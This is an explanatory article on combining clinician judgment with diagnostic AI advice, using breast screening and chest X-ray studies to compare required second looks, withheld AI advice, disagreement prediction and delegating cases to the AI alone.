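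The protocol makes more sense where wrongly switching to the AI's answer is especially harmful or where clinicians are about as accurate as the AI. In breast screening, for example, a hospital could apply the old second-reader rule only to the AI's all-clears. A radiologist who had recorded a suspicious finding would then need more than a low AI score to drop it, but she could still act on the AI's flags.

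Most of the loss seems to occur in the fourth step, when the clinician has already recorded an answer and has little reason to look again. The veterinary radiologists could see the AI's output and revise their answers, but they kept their original answers in about 95% of their disagreements with it.

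## Required second looks and withheld advice

The veterinary radiologists who recorded their answers first could ignore the AI's disagreements, and nearly always did. A hospital can instead require a response in selected cases. Its software can alert a radiologist who has just called an image normal, ask her for a written reason if she rejects the alert, or send the case to a colleague. AI Consult's red alerts, which clinicians had to acknowledge, were a mild form of this requirement. A required second look should mainly raise the correct switch rate, because the clinician has to reconsider advice she might have ignored.

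A second rule withholds some of the AI's advice. If a hospital can predict which of the AI's answers are likely to be wrong or to mislead clinicians, it can show them only the rest, which should lower the wrong switch rate.

### The safety net in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, the largest test of a required second look. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German screening program, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

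Radiologists could use their normal viewing software or a viewer from the company Vara, which offered two kinds of AI advice. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the worklist, and it had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones:

1. The radiologist reads the mammogram without any AI marks.
2. If she calls it suspicious, no alert appears.
3. If she calls it unsuspicious but the AI's score is above a set threshold, an alert appears and the software outlines the suspicious region.
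4. She reviews her decision and accepts or rejects the suggestion.

Under this protocol, radiologists commit to a reading before the AI can issue an alert, and the alert warns of only one type of possible error. This is much like the old second-reader rule. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer.

| Step | Women | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
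| AI score above the threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist saw an alert after an unsuspicious reading | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists in PRAIM changed their reading after almost half the alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists had moved towards the AI in only about 5% of disagreements. The PRAIM alerts were rare, concerned the images that the AI rated as most suspicious, and required an answer. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net mammograms, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal and 30 seconds on the rest.

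Radiologists also accepted many wrong alerts. Of the 1,077 alerts they accepted, 873 did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. If the women whom the conference cleared were all free of cancer, radiologists accepted at least 43% of the wrong alerts. This wrong switch rate is high, but each wrong switch only sent a mammogram to the conference, which cleared 61% of these mammograms. Recalls after accepted alerts found cancer in 204 women and no cancer in 337. That means 38% of these recalls found cancer, a much higher share than the 14.5% for all recalls in the AI group.

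The correct switch rate was not yet known because nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. If 5% were, radiologists dismissed 58 correct alerts and the correct switch rate was 78%. If rejected alerts were correct as often as accepted ones (19%), the rate was 48%, and radiologists could not tell correct alerts from incorrect ones. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out by following the women for two to three years.

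### What the choice of viewer leaves open

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. But PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each mammogram, and they could already see the "normal" tag when they chose.

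Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read all the mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the others, partly because the viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This switching left the control group with more than its share of suspicious mammograms. The researchers learned of the habit during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read the mammograms and on how many had the normal tag.

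The results depend heavily on this correction. Before it, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and recalls were 16% more common with AI. The correction roughly doubled the gain in detection and removed the increase in recalls. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, gave a difference of 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain in either direction. For example, if radiologists also moved the most worrying of the mammograms without a normal tag to their old viewer, the true benefit of AI would be larger than the estimate.

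It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the safety net, because the normal tags were introduced with it. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, which could explain most of the one extra cancer per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them, since one suspicious reading is enough to call a conference.

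Some of these 204 cancers may not have needed to be found. Sixty-one (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and sometimes never do. Ductal carcinoma in situ made up 19% of all cancers in the study.

### Sending the AI's flags to a colleague

A colleague who reviews an AI alert doesn't have to admit that she may have been wrong a minute earlier, as the original radiologist would. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement at four screening sites in Hungary. Two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. If they decided not to recall the woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, a third, highly experienced radiologist looked at the regions it had marked and made the final decision.

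The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), tested a similar extra review. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues instead sent the AI's flags to the ordinary German consensus meeting. That study's figures are the results of double reading plus AI minus those of double reading alone.

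| | AI flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 0.9 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 0.8 |
| German consensus meeting | 861 | 149 | 10 | 1.2 |
| PRAIM alerts | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 9.1 |

In Hungary and in GEMINI, reviewers dismissed 96% of the flags. Most of these dismissals were probably right rather than signs of automation neglect, because about 99 of every 100 flags did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. PRAIM's threshold was much stricter, and its alerts were about ten times as likely to lead to a diagnosis. A stricter threshold can save a lot of work while missing few additional cancers. In a simulation of GEMINI with a higher threshold, the AI flagged a third fewer mammograms and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers.

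The number of radiologists who review each flag may also matter. In the second Hungarian pilot, three radiologists read every flagged mammogram and one of them then made the decision. Of the 22 women recalled, 13 had cancer. In routine use, one radiologist reviewed each flag alone, and 11 of the 48 women recalled had cancer. The hospital had also changed the AI's threshold between the two periods, so the extra opinions may not explain the difference.

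Reviewers may hold AI flags to a higher standard than flags from colleagues. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, any mammogram flagged by either of two radiologists or by the AI went to a consensus discussion. The AI was Lunit's software, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussions led to recall for 4.6% of mammograms flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Yet 22% of the recalls from AI-only flags found cancer, compared with 3.4% of the recalls from single-radiologist flags.

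Every 1,000 flags from the AI would lead to 46 recalls and ten cancers found, compared with 142 recalls and five cancers found for a single radiologist's flags. If the panels had applied the same standard to both, we would expect similar shares of the recalls to find cancer. But the difference doesn't prove under-reliance, because the AI's flags may have been easier to sort into harmless and worrying ones. In that case, recalling more of them would have found few extra cancers.

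Reviewers can also leave too many of the AI's errors uncorrected. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either the AI or a radiologist read each mammogram first, and a second radiologist made the final decision. The AI alone correctly cleared 71.5% of women without cancer. The second radiologists raised this to 79.5% by overruling some of its false alarms, but the final figure was 83.6% when a radiologist had read first.

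### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

None of these deployments gives a final count of correct flags that reviewers dismissed, because a woman whose flag they dismiss usually gets no further tests. Lehnen and colleagues counted every such woman as free of cancer. Their consensus meeting dismissed 712 flags that only the AI had raised, and any cancers among them are missing from the results.

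The Hungarian data give a provisional limit on how many correct flags reviewers dismissed. In routine use, Ng and colleagues knew of 253 cancers, and the radiologists and the extra review together had found 249 of them. Reviewers could therefore have dismissed at most four correct flags among the cancers known at the time, and they acted on 11, which would be a correct switch rate of at least 73%. But these women are screened every two years, and the paper appeared at most 16 months after their screening, so more cancers could still have come to light.

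A study with longer follow-up found such dismissals do happen. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British centers and replaced one of the two readers with AI. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases. They corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found before or at their next screening.

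Even on a second look, a reviewer may dismiss a correct AI flag because they see nothing wrong in the image. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (2024) examined Norwegian women whose cancer appeared between screenings. In 120 of these cases, the AI had given the earlier mammogram its highest score, and in 93 of those it had marked the place where the cancer later appeared. Four radiologists who knew where the cancer was then reviewed the images and judged that only 25 of the 93 showed a significant sign of it. In the other 68, a reviewer could reasonably have dismissed the flag based on the image, even though cancer later appeared at the marked place.

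Requiring a written reason for each dismissal could help separate these cases from careless ones. A colleague can check "unchanged since 2021", and "nothing visible" at least shows what the radiologist thought. These deployments provide no evidence on whether writing a reason also changes the decision.

### When hiding advice helps

In principle, withheld advice can't mislead anyone, but it can't correct anyone either. In the earlier notation (q for how often the AI is right in disagreements, C and W for the correct and wrong switch rates), showing the advice changes accuracy on disagreements by:

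q × C − (1 − q) × W

The first term is the share of cases that advice corrects, and the second is the share that it makes wrong. Hiding the advice improves accuracy only if the second is larger. With the switch rates from Chanda and colleagues' study (64% and 35%), hiding it helps when q is below about 35%. Advice that was right in only half of disagreements would still have been worth showing to those physicians, because they rejected a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice.

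A hospital therefore needs to predict how the AI's advice will affect the clinician, as well as whether the advice is right. Researchers tried to do this in a 2023 crossover study in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, with 40 clinicians and 200 knee ligaments. The same clinicians worked with and without AI, so the researchers could see whose answers improved with it and whose got worse. They used this data to predict when AI would correct a clinician and when it would mislead one. Software could then hide the advice in cases where it was likely to mislead.

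A prediction like this applies to particular readers and a particular AI. A specialist who rarely needs correcting would benefit from a stricter filter than a trainee would. Clinicians who know the AI has withheld its answer may also act differently than they would have without any AI, so estimates of the benefit from existing data could be wrong if they assume otherwise.

### How clinicians react when the AI abstains

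Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Selective prediction means showing only those AI predictions that seem reliable. Three common causes of acute respiratory failure are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them.

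The AI gave each of 45 real patients a score for each cause, which made 135 predictions. The researchers picked out 28 very inaccurate predictions, which had an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 were 91% accurate. Each clinician diagnosed and chose treatments for three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six patients, 125 clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 inaccurate predictions.

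The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions covered by the 28 bad predictions.

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition the patient did not have | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the bad predictions restored nearly all the lost accuracy. It seemed to help nurse practitioners and physician assistants most. Their accuracy was 51% when the bad predictions were shown and 66% when they were hidden, compared with 59% and 63% for physicians. The study was too small to test this difference between the professions.

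But when the AI abstained, clinicians made fewer unnecessary diagnoses and missed more real ones than they did without AI. The increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by about a third, a statistically significant increase. For a patient who can't breathe, a missed treatment may be much worse than an unnecessary one, so the two conditions may not be equally safe even though overall accuracy was similar.

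Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention on pneumonia to mean that the patient did not have it, although they had to pass a check that they understood the message. They may also have focused on the conditions whose scores they could see. They rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained, which may have changed how they reasoned. Since the cases without AI always came first, tiredness or practice could also have affected the results.

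The researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to hide, which no hospital can do for a new patient. A real filter would hide more good advice and let more bad advice through. The results therefore show how clinicians respond to a nearly ideal filter, and selective prediction would probably help less in practice.

In a sense, PRAIM's software also withheld advice on about 39% of the mammograms in its AI group, which had neither a normal tag nor a safety-net score because the AI wasn't confident either way. A mammogram without a normal tag was more likely to show cancer, so the missing advice suggested the opposite of what it may have suggested to Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians. Some radiologists acted on this by moving those mammograms to their other viewer. Designers of such systems have to decide what a missing answer should mean and make sure clinicians read it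 that way.

### Predicting disagreement

Another approach is to predict whether the radiologist will disagree with the AI and use the prediction to direct her attention. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, designed such a system based on data from 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital that uses DrAid, an AI tool for chest X-rays. A second model would predict disagreement on each possible finding, and the software would sort the findings into four groups.

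| Prediction | Finding | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Urgent | Must answer yes or no before submitting the report |
| Disagreement | Less urgent | Sees it in a list and can add it |
| Agreement | AI says present | Finds it already in the report and can remove it |
| Agreement | AI says absent | Can search for it |

The system combines both rules. When it predicts that the radiologist and the AI will disagree about an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung, it requires the radiologist to answer without seeing the AI's answer. If the radiologist's answer then conflicts with an AI prediction that another model rates as trustworthy, the system asks a colleague whether the patient has a collapsed lung, without revealing either answer.

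Sanchez and colleagues used weighted coin flips to simulate the model that predicts disagreement, rather than building one, and estimated only the radiologist's workload, which fell by 4.8% under their main assumptions. Workload would instead rise by 12% if the model wrongly predicted disagreement for 10% of the findings on which the radiologist and the AI agreed, rather than the assumed 3%. Disagreement was rare, averaging 6.5% according to the paper's text and 5.3% according to its table, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many unnecessary questions.

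The study did not measure accuracy, and its training data give reason to worry about it. One radiologist had read more than 99% of the cases, with the AI's output on screen. A model trained on these data would learn his habits, including any automation bias. If he usually accepted a certain kind of wrong finding, the model would predict his agreement and the software would put the finding straight into the report, even though such errors most need a second look.

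### Letting the AI or the radiologist decide alone

In Sanchez and colleagues' system, a radiologist still signs every report. Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray experiment to consider a more radical rule, which assigns each case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with AI. They found that as long as radiologists keep making the same mistakes in combining evidence, most cases should go to either the AI or the radiologist alone, and few to the radiologist with AI.

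This is surprising, because a radiologist with AI has more information than either has alone. But the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and counted shared evidence twice, and AI improved their accuracy in only about a quarter of assessments. The table uses a hypothetical example to show how this leads to separate decisions, listing errors per 100 cases by the AI's reported probability of disease.

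| AI's probability | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI, mistakes persist | Radiologist with AI, mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 20 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| High | 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

In the first row, AI helps the radiologist, but she still rejects some correct all-clears and so does worse than the AI alone. In the middle row, the AI has low confidence and its output misleads her, so she does better without it. The best policy is to let the AI decide the first and last groups and the radiologist alone decide the middle one. With 100 cases in each group, this policy produces 19 errors, compared with 25 when the radiologist has AI in every case.

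The answer changes if training or better software corrects the mistakes. The radiologist with AI would then do at least as well as either alone in every row and make 15 errors in total. The only reason left to let the AI decide alone would be to save her time, which makes sense in the first row, where she adds nothing. But both mistakes would have to be corrected, because giving the AI more weight can make diagnoses less accurate while radiologists still count shared evidence twice.

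Eisemann and colleagues calculated what delegation would have done to screening in PRAIM if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 57%. Compared with the control group, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Delegation would have spared the other 1,885 a recall and missed those 20 cancers.

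### Who answers for a delegated decision

If the AI clears a woman's mammogram, no one looks at it, and she turns out to have cancer, it is unclear who is responsible. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, lists liability and oversight among the issues hospitals have to settle before they can use AI responsibly, and Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI may replace a second reader. The EU's rules for high-risk systems also assume that a person can override the output, which is difficult if nobody sees the case.

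This is a good reason to be careful about delegation, but it doesn't show that a radiologist should see the AI's advice in every case. A radiologist who signs every report and usually accepts the software's answer can be blamed for errors but isn't much of a check on the software. Delegating cases to the radiologist alone also creates a legal problem, because if she misses a cancer that the AI had found, the patient's lawyer will ask why the hospital hid the AI's answer from her.

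### What counts as a correct answer

The best way to divide cases between clinicians and AI depends on how researchers decide which diagnoses are correct. If the five chest radiologists who set the standard in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment make the same errors as other radiologists, an AI that avoids those errors will look wrong, and the rule will send it too few cases. A hospital that sets its own rule for delegating cases would need to check its results against more than one standard, as those researchers did.

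Breast screening shows how much the standard can matter. Lehnen and colleagues counted only the cancers that their study found. By that standard, the average radiologist caught 77% of cancers, the AI caught 89%, and two radiologists with the AI caught 100% by definition. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months, so it included many cancers that appeared later. Its first readers caught 44% of cancers and Google's AI caught 54%. The AI had also flagged a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings. With a short follow-up, those flags would have counted as false alarms, and a filter trained on such data would learn to hide flags like these.

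The number of cancers found also doesn't reflect how dangerous they are. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 cancers the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and the radiologists found all four. A rule that let the AI decide alone could therefore find more cancers but miss more of the dangerous ones.

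### Context that only the clinician has

Delegating to the AI also discards whatever the clinician knows that the software doesn't. CheXpert used only the X-ray, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study became more accurate when given the patient's history. In GEMINI, reviewers dismissed over half of the AI's extra flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. A suspicious-looking spot that has not changed for years is usually harmless, so dismissing a flag for that reason is good judgment, even though a simple count would include it as a rejection of the AI.

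This objection is strongest when the missing information is easy to find and often changes the decision. It weakens as developers give the software more of the record, as Vara did by including earlier mammograms where available. The software will still lack some context, such as a lump that the patient mentioned to the radiographer but nobody wrote down. A delegation rule based only on the AI's output cannot identify these patients, so a hospital would need to let staff send a case for human reading before the AI's decision becomes final.
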